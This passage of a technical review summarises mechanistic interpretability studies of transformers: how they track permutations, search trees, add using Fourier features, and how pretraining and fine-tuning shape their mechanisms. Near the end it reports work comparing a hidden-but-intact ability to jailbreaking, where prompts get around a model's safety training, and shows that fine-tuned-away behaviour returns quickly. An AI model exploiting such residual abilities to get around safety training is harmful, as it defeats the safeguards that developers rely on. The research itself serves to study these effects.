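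Researchers can distinguish the associative algorithm from the sequential one by counting the positions they have to patch at each layer. Before layer 1, the two runs differ only at the first position, so patching that position is enough. In the associative algorithm, layer 1 combines a₁ with a₂ at position 2, and the last position later depends on that result. The patch must therefore cover two positions after layer 1, four after layer 2 and eight after layer 3. In the sequential algorithm, the numbers would be two, three and four.

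| Algorithm | Positions to patch | Positions where a probe can read the current order | Parity probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | One more with each layer | One more with each layer | Improves with the order probe, or stays at chance |
| Parallel | Only the first, then suddenly all | All, after a fixed number of layers | Near-perfect after a fixed number of layers |
| Associative | Twice as many with each layer | Twice as many with each layer | Improves with the order probe, or stays at chance |
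| Parity-associative | Twice as many with each layer, with a region of partial restoration | Twice as many with each layer | Near-perfect after a few layers |

The partial restoration comes from pairs whose final orders have opposite parities. After the first few layers, the last position already holds the parity of the corrupted sequence. Patching earlier positions can still restore the parity complement, but it can't change the parity, so the output moves only part of the way to the clean answer. When both sequences have the same parity, the pattern matches that of the associative algorithm.

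### The models learn one of two algorithms

On both problems, the models' patching results fell into two groups, one matching the associative algorithm and the other matching the parity-associative algorithm. Probing produced the same grouping of models. Li and colleagues found no evidence of the sequential or parallel algorithm.

Accuracy alone would have been enough to rule out the sequential algorithm, because a 12-layer model can't carry out 100 instructions at one per layer. The result for the parallel algorithm is more informative, because a transformer could use that algorithm for three objects, but these models didn't.

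In the parity-associative models, patching showed that the network computes parity at around layers 3 to 5. Li and colleagues also tested the patches on pairs with opposite parities and found the predicted error, an answer with the wrong parity. This is strong evidence that the model stores parity separately, because nothing in the associative algorithm would make the errors take that form.

The attention weights agreed with the patching results. Li and colleagues found that some heads in the early layers of parity-associative models attend mainly to odd instructions. They scored each head by the share of sequence lengths at which it gave significantly more attention to odd instructions than to even ones. The best head scored 90.1% in a three-object model and 83.6% in a five-object model, while no head in the associative models scored above 6%. Attention is more useful evidence here than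 it was for Hou and colleagues, because only one of the two remaining algorithms requires heads of this kind.

The two groups also behave differently on long sequences. Both are almost perfect up to roughly the length they trained on, and then their accuracy drops sharply. In the associative models, accuracy on the order and on its parity falls below 98% at the same length, while the parity-associative models stay accurate on parity for longer sequences than they do on order. The associative models generally do better on longer sequences. They also train faster and reach a lower loss.

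### Seeds, starting weights and intermediate training

Two training runs can produce different mechanisms even when they differ only in the order of the training data. Li and colleagues tried up to 12 such orders, along with different architectures, sizes and starting weights. Size made little difference. The table shows the usual outcome of each kind of training on the three-object problem.

| Model | Training before the task | Mechanism learned |
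|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | General text | Roughly half of each |
| GPT-2 | None | Roughly half of each |
| Pythia | General text | Mostly associative |
| Pythia | None | Mostly parity-associative |
| GPT-2 or Pythia | Predicting the next token in artificial documents | Associative |
| GPT-2 or Pythia | Predicting parity | Parity-associative |
| Pythia | General text, then predicting parity | Parity-associative |

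A topic model generated the artificial documents, which consisted only of three-object permutations, so that some permutations were much more common than others in a given document. All the randomly initialised models that first trained on these documents learned the associative algorithm, and a second topic model with different frequencies had the same effect. Documents of uniformly random permutations didn't change the proportions of models that learned each algorithm, so practice with the permutation tokens can't explain the effect.

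Training on parity intervenes more directly, because it teaches the model the first stage of one algorithm. It even changed which algorithm pretrained Pythia models learned, though they otherwise tend to learn the associative one.

Li and colleagues also tried to discourage GPT-2 from relying on parity by training it first on sequences of 10 instructions, then on 25, 50 and 100. Three of five models still learned the parity-associative algorithm, while two learned the associative one. All five did well at length 25. They differed only when training moved to length 50, because the associative models could already handle the longer sequences and the others couldn't.

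The evidence for GPT-2 is weaker than for Pythia because the main patching and probing results come from Pythia. For the comparisons in the table, Li and colleagues classified models after 10,000 training steps by how their accuracy changed with sequence length, without waiting for the full patching and probing patterns to form. This shortcut is reasonable if the accuracy, patching and probing patterns always occur together, but it makes the even split in GPT-2 a less direct result.

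The conference version adds a test in ordinary language, with instructions such as "Swap positions 2 and 3". Li and colleagues report that a pretrained Pythia looked parity-associative, while one trained from scratch looked more like the associative type. This is the reverse of Pythia's usual outcome on the symbolic task. With only one model of each kind, the difference may be chance, but it suggests that which algorithm the model learns depends on how the task is written.

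### Finding a path through a tree

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) examined one algorithm in much finer detail. They trained a six-layer transformer from scratch, with one attention head per layer and 1.2 million parameters, about a hundredth of GPT-2's size.

Their program generates random binary trees with 16 numbered nodes. The model reads a shuffled list of the tree's edges, then a goal node and the root, and must output the path from the root to the goal. After training on 150,000 trees, it got the entire path right for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees. There are about 2 × 10²⁰ possible labelled trees, so the model can't have memorised them.

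Suppose the edges include 9→4, 9→7, 4→2, 4→11 and 2→5, and the model has to get from 9 to 5. The next node could be 4 or 7, and a forward search would have to explore both branches. A backward search is simpler, because each node except the root has exactly one parent. The parent of 5 is 2, the parent of 2 is 4 and the parent of 4 is 9, so the next node is 4.

Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that the model searches backward from the goal. The first layer copies each edge's start node to the position of its end node, so for the edge from 2 to 5, the position of 5 also holds 2. It also copies the goal to the last position. In each later layer, an attention head, which they call a deduction head, finds the edge that ends at the node reached so far and copies its start node to the last position. With five layers left, the model can climb five edges.

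For longer paths, the model also runs backward searches from other nodes. It stores the results at positions the task no longer needs, such as commas or tokens whose information it has already copied elsewhere. Brinkmann and colleagues call these register tokens. If the last position holds the path B→C→G and a register token holds A→E→B, the model can join them at B. Many of these searches start before the goal appears in the input.

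When neither method is enough, the model uses a heuristic. The last two layers raise the scores of the current node's non-leaf children. This is a good guess when the goal is far away.

### Causal scrubbing

Brinkmann and colleagues tested the backward search with causal scrubbing, a method Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022. In causal scrubbing, unlike in ordinary patching, researchers change everything that should be irrelevant if their explanation is right, then check whether the model still performs well.

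According to the proposed algorithm, the head in layer 3 writes the node two edges above the goal. Brinkmann and colleagues therefore take two trees that have the same node in that place but differ elsewhere, and replace the head's output on one tree with its output on the other. If the head passes on only that node, the model should do just as well as before. They measure this from the losses:

*share recovered = (L_scrubbed − L_random) / (L_model − L_random)*

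L_random is the loss of a model that gives every token the same score. A result of 1 means the replacement did not hurt the model's performance, and 0 means the model did no better than uniform guessing.

For paths of up to five edges, the model kept close to 100% of its performance. This is good evidence against a forward search, in which the heads would carry information about other parts of the tree. A head that does nothing would also pass the test, so this result needs support from other evidence. Linear probes provide some, as the F1 score for reading an edge from its end node's position rose from 0.11 before the first layer to 1.00 after it.

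On longer paths, the explanation still worked for the first four layers but not for the last two. After scrubbing, the model often gave wrong answers with high probability, which fits the finding that the last two layers also run the heuristic.

Brinkmann and colleagues tested the register tokens by replacing their vectors after layer 4 with vectors from another tree. This had no effect on performance for paths of up to four edges and very little for paths of five. It significantly hurt performance on longer paths, as the explanation predicts, but didn't eliminate it, because other mechanisms, including the heuristic, also contribute to the answer.

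### What the two studies can rule out

Li and colleagues can reject whole families of algorithms across many models, but not say exactly how a layer combines two permutations. They describe their patterns as "necessary, but not sufficient" conditions for each algorithm, so another algorithm in which the last position depends on ever longer groups of instructions could produce the same doubling pattern. They also suspect that the attention in associative models reflects several overlapping trees, which would be messier than the worked example above.

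Brinkmann and colleagues can identify which node a particular head passes on and rule out explanations in which it carries other relevant information. But they studied one small model and analysed it only on edge lists that run from the leaves up to the root, although it trained on shuffled lists. Their input also uses different tokens for the start and end of an edge, which makes copying easier to trace. Since changing the data order was enough to change the mechanism in the permutation models, a second training run on trees might not produce the same register tokens or heuristic.

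### Later work on state tracking

Later experiments with longer sequences suggest that transformers don't learn the associative algorithm in a fully general form. *Sequential-Parallel Duality in Prefix Scannable Models* (2025) describes a GPT-2 architecture trained from scratch on sequences of 4 to 18 permutations of five objects and tested on sequences of up to 180. It did slightly worse than Mamba, a recurrent alternative to the transformer. A new architecture built around a prefix scan, the same kind of grouping that the associative algorithm uses, had a very low error rate even on sequences far longer than those in training.

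In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) rewrote the permutation task as computer code, with print statements that sometimes reveal the current state. Transformers still failed, while some linear recurrent networks, which carry a state from one token to the next, did very well.

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) questions whether five-object permutations are the right model for practical tasks. It divides state tracking into four levels: setting a constant, overwriting a variable, updating a variable from its own value (as in x = x + 5), and swapping variables. The five-object problem belongs to the hardest level, swapping, while much of what language models must track may be easier. Transformers trained directly on the benchmark couldn't learn this level even at the lengths used in training.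 The models of Li and colleagues did learn it at length 100, so success must depend heavily on the training setup.

Writing out intermediate steps changes the theoretical limit, because the model runs all its layers again for each step. With enough steps, a transformer can solve the five-object problem at any length. In practice, results vary between models. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* tested ten models on five documents, each describing 1,000 events in which room assignments change. Three models solved all five by reasoning alone, but five solved at most one.

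### Algorithms missing from the list

Comparing candidate algorithms can only identify one that someone has already thought of. The sequential, parallel and associative algorithms came from earlier work. Li and colleagues added the parity-associative algorithm and knew of no previous proposal for it. Without it, about half of their GPT-2 models would have matched no candidate, or might have been mistaken for slightly noisy associative models, because the associative and parity-associative algorithms produce the same patching patterns whenever the parities match.

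A network that matches every candidate poorly may be using an algorithm that isn't on the list, and Li and colleagues include a category for models that learned neither mechanism. But if an unlisted algorithm produces the same patterns as a listed one, researchers can mistake it for the listed one. More tests make this mistake less likely, although several explanations may still fit the same network.

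Models that track things in ordinary language may well use algorithms that aren't on this list. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* studies larger language models on natural-language tasks with several state changes. These models retrieve the relevant information and combine it at the last token, rather than building up the state token by token or layer by layer. The parallel algorithm is probably the closest of the four, but it was designed for permutations of three objects and doesn't describe how a model would retrieve the relevant sentences from a text.

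## Pretrained and random starting weights compared: how GPT-2 adds

In Li and colleagues' permutation models, pretraining changed which algorithm Pythia usually learned but made no clear difference to GPT-2. For addition, however, GPT-2's starting weights matter a great deal. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024), Zhou, Fu and colleagues fine-tuned the largest GPT-2 to add two numbers and examined how it did so. They then trained the same network from random weights for comparison.

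The main model is GPT-2-XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. A program pairs up the numbers from 0 to 260 and puts each pair into one of five templates, such as "Put together 15 and 93" or "Total of 15 and 93". No sum exceeds 520, and GPT-2 encodes every number up to 520 as a single token. After 50 passes through 27,400 questions, the model answered 99.74% of new questions correctly.

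Zhou and colleagues first applied the logit lens to each layer. Between layers 20 and 30, the top-scoring number was rarely the right answer but often within 10 of it. The network seems to estimate the sum and then refine it, which would be surprising if it were retrieving memorised answers.

### Addition as a sum of waves

The logit lens also works on the output of a single attention or MLP module, giving each number from 0 to 520 a score that shows what the module adds to the prediction. These scores often rise and fall at regular intervals across the number range. For 15 + 93, the MLP in layer 33 raises the scores of all even numbers, and the attention module in layer 40 gives higher scores to numbers that have the same remainder as 108 when divided by 5 or 10.

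Fourier analysis describes a curve like this as a sum of waves:

*score of n = Σₖ [aₖ cos(2πkn/520) + bₖ sin(2πkn/520)]*

The k-th wave repeats every 520/k numbers, which is its period. A period-2 wave peaks at every second number, while a period-520 wave rises and falls once over the whole range. The coefficients aₖ and bₖ set the wave's height and the position of its peaks. Zhou and colleagues use the term "Fourier features" for representations of numbers in which a few waves are much larger than the rest. In the fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, the prominent short-period waves have periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. The MLPs also produce some large long-period waves.

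A short wave represents a remainder. If a wave with a period of 10 peaks at 108, it also peaks at 98, 118 and every other number that ends in 8. The network can find this remainder without computing the full sum, because 15 ends in 5, 93 ends in 3, and 5 + 3 = 8. The long waves give the sum's approximate size. If they narrow it to between 101 and 115, the answer must be 108, the only number in that range that ends in 8.

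The table shows four waves that all reach their maximum height of 1 at 108.

| Number | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 520 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 108 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 107 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.9999 |
| 98 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.993 |
| 58 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.82 |

The long wave hardly separates 107 from 108, and the short waves can't separate 58 from 108. The hardest number to rule out is 98, because the short waves can't separate it from 108 either and the long wave is less than 1% lower there than at 108. A network therefore needs long waves with very large amplitudes, or several long waves with different periods. In GPT-2-XL, the five largest waves in the final scores are enough to make 108 the top answer.

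Zhou and colleagues also tested the model with all but one wave removed. With only the period-2 wave, it still got odd and even right 99.59% of the time. With only the period-520 wave, more than 96% of its answers were wrong, though they clustered around the right one. Placing a peak at exactly the right one of 520 positions is much harder than choosing between two.

### Filtering out the waves

To test whether the model depends on these waves, Zhou and colleagues removed some of them from the outputs of the attention modules, the MLPs or both. Their filter changes each output as little as possible while setting the chosen waves to zero in the scores. They count waves with a period of 10.4 or less as short (high-frequency) and the rest as long (low-frequency). The table gives the model's accuracy after filtering, which was 99.74% without the filter.

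| Waves removed | From attention (%) | From MLPs (%) | From both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 99.12 | 35.89 | 5.94 |
| Short | 78.36 | 98.10 | 27.08 |

The MLPs mainly supply the magnitude, and attention mainly supplies the remainders. (One sentence in the paper swaps the roles of the long and short waves, but its abstract agrees with these results.) The two kinds of module also serve as controls for each other. Removing long waves from attention does little harm, so the drop to 35.89% from removing them in the MLPs isn't just a general effect of removing long waves.

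The wrong answers fit this account too. Without long waves in the MLPs, the model's answers were off by multiples of 10, such as 10, 50 or 100, so the last digit was still right but the magnitude was wrong. Without short waves in attention, every error was smaller than 6, so the magnitude was right but the last digit was wrong.

The division of labour between attention and the MLPs isn't complete, however. If they failed independently, removing short waves from both should leave an accuracy of about 77% (0.7836 × 0.9810), but the actual figure is 27.08%. The MLPs evidently supply much of the remainder information when attention can't, even though the model barely needs them to when attention is intact. The same is true of long waves, where independent failures would leave an accuracy of about 36% and the actual figure is 5.94%.

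Zhou and colleagues found the same kind of waves when they wrote the questions in a different format, "15,93+", and when they fine-tuned GPT-2-XL on multiplication. The multiplication model reached only 74.58% accuracy, so a model can have these waves and still often answer wrongly.

### The same network from random weights

Zhou and colleagues then trained GPT-2-XL on the addition questions from scratch. They used a higher learning rate than for the pretrained model and made 500 passes through the data, ten times as many. They also trained GPT-2 small from scratch, with and without the pretrained model's embedding matrix.

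| Model | Starting weights | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | Pretrained | 99.74 |
| GPT-2-XL | Random | 94.44 |
| GPT-2 small | Random | 53.95 |
| GPT-2 small | Random, except for pretrained embeddings | 100 |

The GPT-2-XL trained from scratch had no Fourier features in its embeddings or in the scores from its modules. The MLP in layer 40 alone determined the prediction. All the model's answers were within 2 of the correct sum, and many of the wrong ones were off by one. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the model only approximates the sum's magnitude and never computes remainders.

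The model trained from scratch has learned a different way to add, not just the fine-tuned model's method with a part missing. It gets 94.44% accuracy without any prominent short waves, whereas the fine-tuned model's accuracy fell to 27.08% when Zhou and colleagues removed the short waves from both kinds of module. The model trained from scratch must therefore estimate magnitude much more precisely.

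In GPT-2 small, much of the benefit of pretraining comes from the embeddings. Zhou and colleagues kept the pretrained embeddings fixed and gave every other weight a random starting value. Accuracy rose from 53.95% to 100%, and the model learned much faster. The result was the same for all five seeds. The pretrained attention heads and MLPs can't explain the improvement, because the new model didn't have them.

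Pretrained embeddings differ from random ones in many ways besides their Fourier features. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-2's number embeddings cluster by magnitude and by whether the number is a multiple of 10, and either property could help a network add. To isolate the effect of the Fourier features, they could have removed only the short-period waves from the embeddings and trained the model again. GPT-2 also uses its embeddings to score possible output tokens, so the pretrained table may help at both the input and the output.

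### Do the waves in the embeddings encode remainders?

Four of the same researchers later questioned part of their own reasoning. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found large waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every model they examined that had been trained on ordinary text. The waves also appear in a simple count of how often each number occurs in the training text. That count can't be used to determine whether a particular number is even, so the waves alone don't show that a model has usable information about remainders.

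They prove this with embeddings that consist of a single value per number:

*e(n) = A × (last digit of n) + B × (n without its last digit)*

With A = 1 and B = 100, the number 108 becomes 8 + 1,000 = 1,008. The last digit contributes a wave with a period of 10, whatever the value of B. But the embeddings are in the same order as the numbers, so the last digits repeatedly cycle from 0 to 9 along the line. A linear classifier can divide the line into at most ten stretches, so for the numbers from 0 to 999, it can identify the last digit at most 10.9% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

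Fu and colleagues therefore trained linear probes to predict remainders and scored them with Cohen's κ, which is 0% for guessing and 100% for a perfect probe. Probes on an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, did no better than chance, even though the LSTM had larger waves than a transformer trained on the same text. Probes on the embeddings of GPT-2 small scored 99.4% for remainders modulo 2, 98.5% modulo 5 and 99.9% modulo 10, but failed for remainders modulo 3 and 7.

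Most of the GPT-2 result therefore still holds despite the criticism. GPT-2's embeddings contain usable remainders, and the filtering experiments show that the fine-tuned model depends on the short waves in its module outputs.

Another experiment comes closer to isolating what the embeddings contribute. Fu and colleagues pretrained two 300-million-parameter transformers on text, but for one of them they replaced every number with a random number drawn at the usual frequencies. Both models developed the waves, but only the one pretrained on normal text developed usable remainders. When the researchers fine-tuned both to add numbers of up to six or nine digits, the model pretrained on normal text learned much faster. The altered text may also have weakened other knowledge about numbers, so remainders might not account for the whole difference.

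### Models trained from scratch can learn remainders too

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) studies small networks that learn Fourier features from random weights. Zhou and colleagues' statement that pretraining is crucial for this mechanism is therefore too strong as a general claim. The small networks' task is modular addition, where sums wrap around like hours on a clock and the answer itself is a remainder.

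Fu and colleagues found that ordinary addition can have the same effect if numbers take up several tokens. Their tokenizer splits long numbers into groups of three digits. To add 250,600 and 100,700, the model must add 600 and 700 in the last group, write 300 and carry 1. The 300 is the sum's remainder modulo 1,000, which also determines its remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10. Probes could read remainders almost perfectly from transformers trained from scratch on numbers of up to nine digits, with both training algorithms the researchers tried.

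They did not get this result when every number and every sum fitted into one token, as in Zhou and colleagues' task. The embeddings then varied with the seed and the training algorithm, and the remainder probes stayed near chance. With one of the two seeds used with the AdamW algorithm, the network never learned to answer new questions. Such a task doesn't force a network to treat the last digit separately, because each sum is one of several hundred possible tokens.

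The number base also affects which remainders a model learns. Models trained from scratch to add in base 15 learned usable representations of remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15 instead of 2, 5 and 10. The absence of Fourier features in the from-scratch GPT-2-XL therefore reflects the task and its tokenization as much as the lack of pretraining. Through pretraining on text, a model learns remainders that this version of the task doesn't force it to learn.

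### Pretrained models without fine-tuning

To check whether GPT-2-XL had learned its method only during fine-tuning, Zhou and colleagues looked at two larger pretrained models, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and Phi-2 (2.7 billion). They left the weights unchanged and put four worked examples in the prompt. The module outputs in both models had large waves with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, much like those in the fine-tuned GPT-2-XL.

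The models' mistakes also resembled those of a network that gets the last digit right but the magnitude wrong. GPT-J's wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 in 93% of cases, and Phi-2's in 73%. Zhou and colleagues couldn't inspect the internal values of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM-2, but they could count errors. All of GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10, as were 87% of PaLM-2's.

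The error counts alone are weak evidence, because a person who adds column by column and forgets to carry a 1 also gets an answer that is off by 10 or 100. The waves in GPT-J and Phi-2 are better evidence, but Zhou and colleagues report filtering results only for the fine-tuned GPT-2-XL. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) gives a related account of GPT-J, in which numbers lie on a helix.

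### LEGO: an earlier comparison with BERT

Researchers at Microsoft had compared pretrained and random starting weights two years earlier. Zhang, Backurs and colleagues (2022), in *Unveiling Transformers with LEGO*, introduced a task called Learning Equality and Group Operations, or LEGO. The model reads a shuffled set of assignments and must give the value of every variable:

*a = +1; b = −a; e = +b; d = −f; c = +d; f = +e*

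Starting from a, the chain gives b = −1, e = −1, f = −1, d = 1 and c = 1. Zhang and colleagues used BERT, which reads text in both directions, unlike GPT-2. They trained it on chains of 12 variables but gave it the correct values of only the first six, then tested whether it could work out the later ones.

Both pretrained BERT and BERT with random starting weights learned the first six variables. Pretrained BERT did far better on the later ones and needed far fewer passes through the data. Replacing "=" and "−" with arbitrary tokens made no difference, so its advantage probably didn't come from knowing what these symbols mean.

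Zhang and colleagues suspected the advantage came from two kinds of attention head, which they found in BERT before training it on LEGO. Association heads attend from a token to other copies of the same token, linking the a in "a = +1" to the a in "b = −a". Manipulation heads attend to nearby tokens, which lets a value move from one side of an assignment to the other.

The researchers tested this by training the attention heads of a randomly initialised BERT to produce the two patterns, using random data rather than real text. They then trained the model on LEGO. It did much better on the later variables than ordinary random BERT and closed the gap with the pretrained model. This test is more specific than transferring GPT-2's embeddings, because the researchers added only the property they thought was responsible.

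Random starting weights also led to a shortcut. When Zhang and colleagues trained models on all 12 variables, those with random weights learned the last variable before almost all the others. A model that follows the chain would not be expected to do this, but the last variable is easy to spot because it appears only once, and its value depends only on whether the number of minus signs is odd or even. The example has two minus signs, so c = 1. In a separate test, the researchers made the shortcut available by supplying the values of the first five variables and the last one. The models then did much worse on the variables in between. Researchers still use LEGO to study this problem, for example in *Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning* (2026).

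### Which pretrained weights help

The useful part of pretraining was in the attention heads for LEGO and in the embeddings for addition. Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning*, found that the location varies even within one kind of network. They trained very small GPT-2-type networks on simple rule-generated sequences, then transferred some of the weights to a new network and fine-tuned it on another task.

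In one case, the model was pretrained to repeat its input and then trained to retrieve an item from a long sequence. Transferring all the weights gave 18.8% accuracy. Transferring only the attention weights and leaving the rest random gave 99.0%, so the other pretrained weights were harmful. For addition with the digits reversed, transferring the MLPs or the entire network worked better than transferring attention alone.

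*Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* (2025) reports a result closer to the one for GPT-2. A three-layer transformer first trained on a smaller version of its task had usable embeddings almost immediately, and its deeper layers could adapt from the start. When the model started from random weights, the embeddings had to develop first.

Pretraining can also slow a network down. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), networks that had learned modular addition needed 1,800 to 2,020 passes through the data to learn multiplication, compared with 1,200 from scratch. They learned subtraction faster, in as few as 640 passes compared with 1,410 from scratch. Of the two tasks, only subtraction uses the same waves as addition.

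Transformers are sensitive to the size of their starting weights, and pretraining changes that size, so some of the apparent benefit may have nothing to do with what a network has learned. Shinnick and colleagues checked for this by shuffling the pretrained weights within each layer, which preserves their sizes but destroys their arrangement. Shuffling removed much of the benefit for addition and retrieval, but only part of the benefit for sorting. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) similarly finds that the gains from training on synthetic data before ordinary text depend on how researchers initialise the random baseline. Zhou and colleagues report no shuffled version of GPT-2-XL, so the size of the weights could explain some of the gap in accuracy between their two large models. It is less likely to explain why only one of them has Fourier features.

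### Can one model stand in for the other?

The GPT-2-XL trained from scratch adds by estimating magnitude, while the fine-tuned model uses a separate magnitude and remainder. The two models have the same architecture, were trained on the same questions, and answer most of them correctly. An account of how one model adds therefore can't be assumed to apply to the other unless someone has compared their mechanisms.

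Pretrained models and models trained from scratch sometimes develop the same component. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a circuit, including a gate, that pretrained models use to learn labels from examples in their prompt. To test whether the same parts would develop without pretraining on text, the researchers trained a four-layer transformer with 3.4 million parameters from scratch on a synthetic version of the task. The model learned the task with four of the five random seeds, and a gate developed in all four of those runs.

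## What fine-tuning changes inside a model

A mechanism in a fine-tuned GPT-2 may have existed before fine-tuning. Zhou and colleagues' comparison with a network trained from random weights doesn't show how much of the mechanism was already there. To find out, researchers have to compare the same model before and after fine-tuning.

Suppose a researcher fine-tunes GPT-2 to find the second smallest number in a list and discovers heads that attend to small numbers. If the pretrained model has no such heads, fine-tuning built a new mechanism, which shows what a network like GPT-2 can learn from this task but little about the pretrained model. If the pretrained model has weaker versions of the same heads, fine-tuning strengthened an existing mechanism and made it easier to study. Or pretrained GPT-2 might already rank numbers for some other purpose, and fine-tuning might only have added a small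 step that uses the ranking to produce the new answer. The researcher's account of the ranking would then apply to both models, but the account of the last step only to the fine-tuned one.

### Wrappers around an old ability

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, tested these possibilities on small models whose original abilities they knew. They mostly avoided models like GPT-2 because nobody knows exactly what such a model can do before fine-tuning.

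Some of the models came from Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into transformer weights. The others had six layers and about 3 million parameters, and learned from scratch on strings of letters generated from a formal grammar. This first stage of training stands in for pretraining. Each example names a task, such as counting how often the letter a occurs in the last 40 positions. The models learned five types of task, including counting letters or pairs of letters, finding where they occur, and naming the letter at a given position.

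Jain and colleagues then fine-tuned the models only to count the letter b, using a learning rate 10 or 100 times lower than the average in the first stage. In some of the fine-tuning data, they planted a shortcut by giving every string exactly one more b than a. A model that could already count a's could then use a simple rule:

*answer = number of a's + 1*

The rule correctly gives 10 for a string with 9 a's and 10 b's, but it also gives 10 for a string with 9 a's and 4 b's.

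Whether a model relied on the shortcut depended on how much it had been trained to count b's in the first stage. If only 0.1% of its counting examples were about b, the fine-tuned model did well only on strings where the shortcut worked. With more of these examples, it learned to count b's properly, even when most but not all of the fine-tuning strings contained the shortcut.

The models that used the shortcut seemed to have lost the ability to count a's. To find out whether it was still there, Jain and colleagues first removed some of the neurons. They chose them by estimating how each removal would affect the loss on the old task of counting a's:

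*change in loss from removing weight w ≈ −w × (∂loss/∂w)*

In models fine-tuned at the lower learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count a's and correspondingly lowered accuracy on b's. Jain and colleagues call the removed part a wrapper, a small transformation that fine-tuning adds on top of an existing ability. They used the old task, counting a's, to choose which neurons to remove, so the pruning is a little like extra training, but removing so few neurons is unlikely to create a counting procedure that wasn't already there.

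Probes gave similar results. Jain and colleagues trained a linear probe on the output of each layer, and in most cases it could predict the number of a's about as well after fine-tuning as before. They tested the probes on strings without the shortcut, so the number of b's didn't reveal the number of a's. The probes did worse only when the model had rarely been trained to count b's and fine-tuning had used the higher learning rate. The compiled models also kept attending to a's after learning to count b's at a low learning rate.

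### How quickly the old ability returns

Jain and colleagues also trained the fine-tuned models to count a's again, which they call reverse fine-tuning. Models with a lot of earlier training on b's recovered within 100 to 1,000 updates, and models with little needed about 3,000. The baseline, a model that had first learned to count b's, needed 4,500 updates to count a's with perfect accuracy, and reached it only at the higher learning rate.

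The baseline is important because any network can eventually learn to count a's. The advantage over it is smallest for models with little practice on b's, the same models in which the pruning test found wrappers. They needed 3,000 updates, compared with 4,500 for the baseline, which is only modest evidence that the old ability survived intact, so the pruning and probing results matter more.

Even training models to give wrong answers didn't erase their ability to count a's. In one experiment, Jain and colleagues trained models to give the number of b's whenever the input asked for the number of a's. Probes could usually still read the number of a's, and reverse fine-tuning was still faster than the baselines. In another experiment, the models had learned several tokens that all meant "count", and fine-tuning used only one of them. Afterward, the models failed to count a's when the input contained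 that token, but models with enough earlier training on b's counted perfectly when the input contained one of the other tokens. Jain and colleagues compare this to jailbreaking, in which users find prompts that get around a model's safety training.

They checked their results on a more realistic model with 91 million parameters, which they trained from scratch on simple children's stories. The model has as many layers and heads as GPT-2 small. They fine-tuned it in several ways to stop writing stories with a plot twist, then trained it to write them again. A GPT-3.5 classifier judged whether each story had a twist.

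| Model | Before retraining | After 30 updates | After 300 | After 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to stop writing twists (filtering and randomisation, higher learning rate) | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Never trained on stories with twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

Both models started with a twist rate of 12%, but the one that had written twists before relearned them much faster than the other learned them. The 12% probably reflects accidental twists or classifier errors, since even the model that had never been trained on twists started there. Fine-tuning on stories without twists, with no other change to the data, left the rate at 44% or higher, so that method hardly removed the behaviour.

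Jain and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities. This claim is weaker than it sounds, because they count a model as having a capability if a linear readout from some layer gives the right answer. By this definition, a model can be capable of counting a's even if it always outputs the wrong number. The claim also covers only models that learned something relevant in pretraining, not models whose earlier abilities are of no use for the new task.

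### GPT-2 and the indirect object

*Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili, 2025) makes the same kind of comparison with GPT-2 small, using indirect object identification. In this task, the model has to complete sentences such as "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Mark gave flowers to". The answer is Rebecca, the name that occurs only once.

Researchers had already found a circuit for this task in pretrained GPT-2. Some of its heads detect the repeated name, others steer attention away from it, and name mover heads copy the remaining name to the output. Backup heads take over if researchers ablate the name movers, and negative name mover heads lower the score of the right answer.

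Chhabra and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on such sentences for up to 100 passes through the data. They measured performance as the logit of the right name minus the logit of the repeated one. In the pretrained model, this difference averaged 3.55, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the repeated one. The average rose to 11.56 after 3 passes and 26.83 after 100.

Chhabra and colleagues found that the mechanism stayed the same throughout but became stronger. The existing heads wrote their results more strongly, new heads began performing the same functions, and some backup heads turned into ordinary name movers. Even the negative name movers, which work against the right answer, became stronger. To measure how much the new heads contributed, the researchers ran only the original circuit inside the fine-tuned model. The new heads accounted for 2.2 of the circuit's 11.50 points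 (about 19%) after 3 passes, but only 0.41 of 26.65 (1.5%) after 100 passes, by which point nearly all of the increase came from the original heads.

They also tried to damage the mechanism by training GPT-2 to answer with the repeated name. After five passes, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to −11.06. One of the main name mover heads now raised the score of the repeated name and lowered the score of the other. The same heads were still involved, but their effect had reversed, so finding the same heads before and after fine-tuning doesn't show that the mechanism is unchanged.

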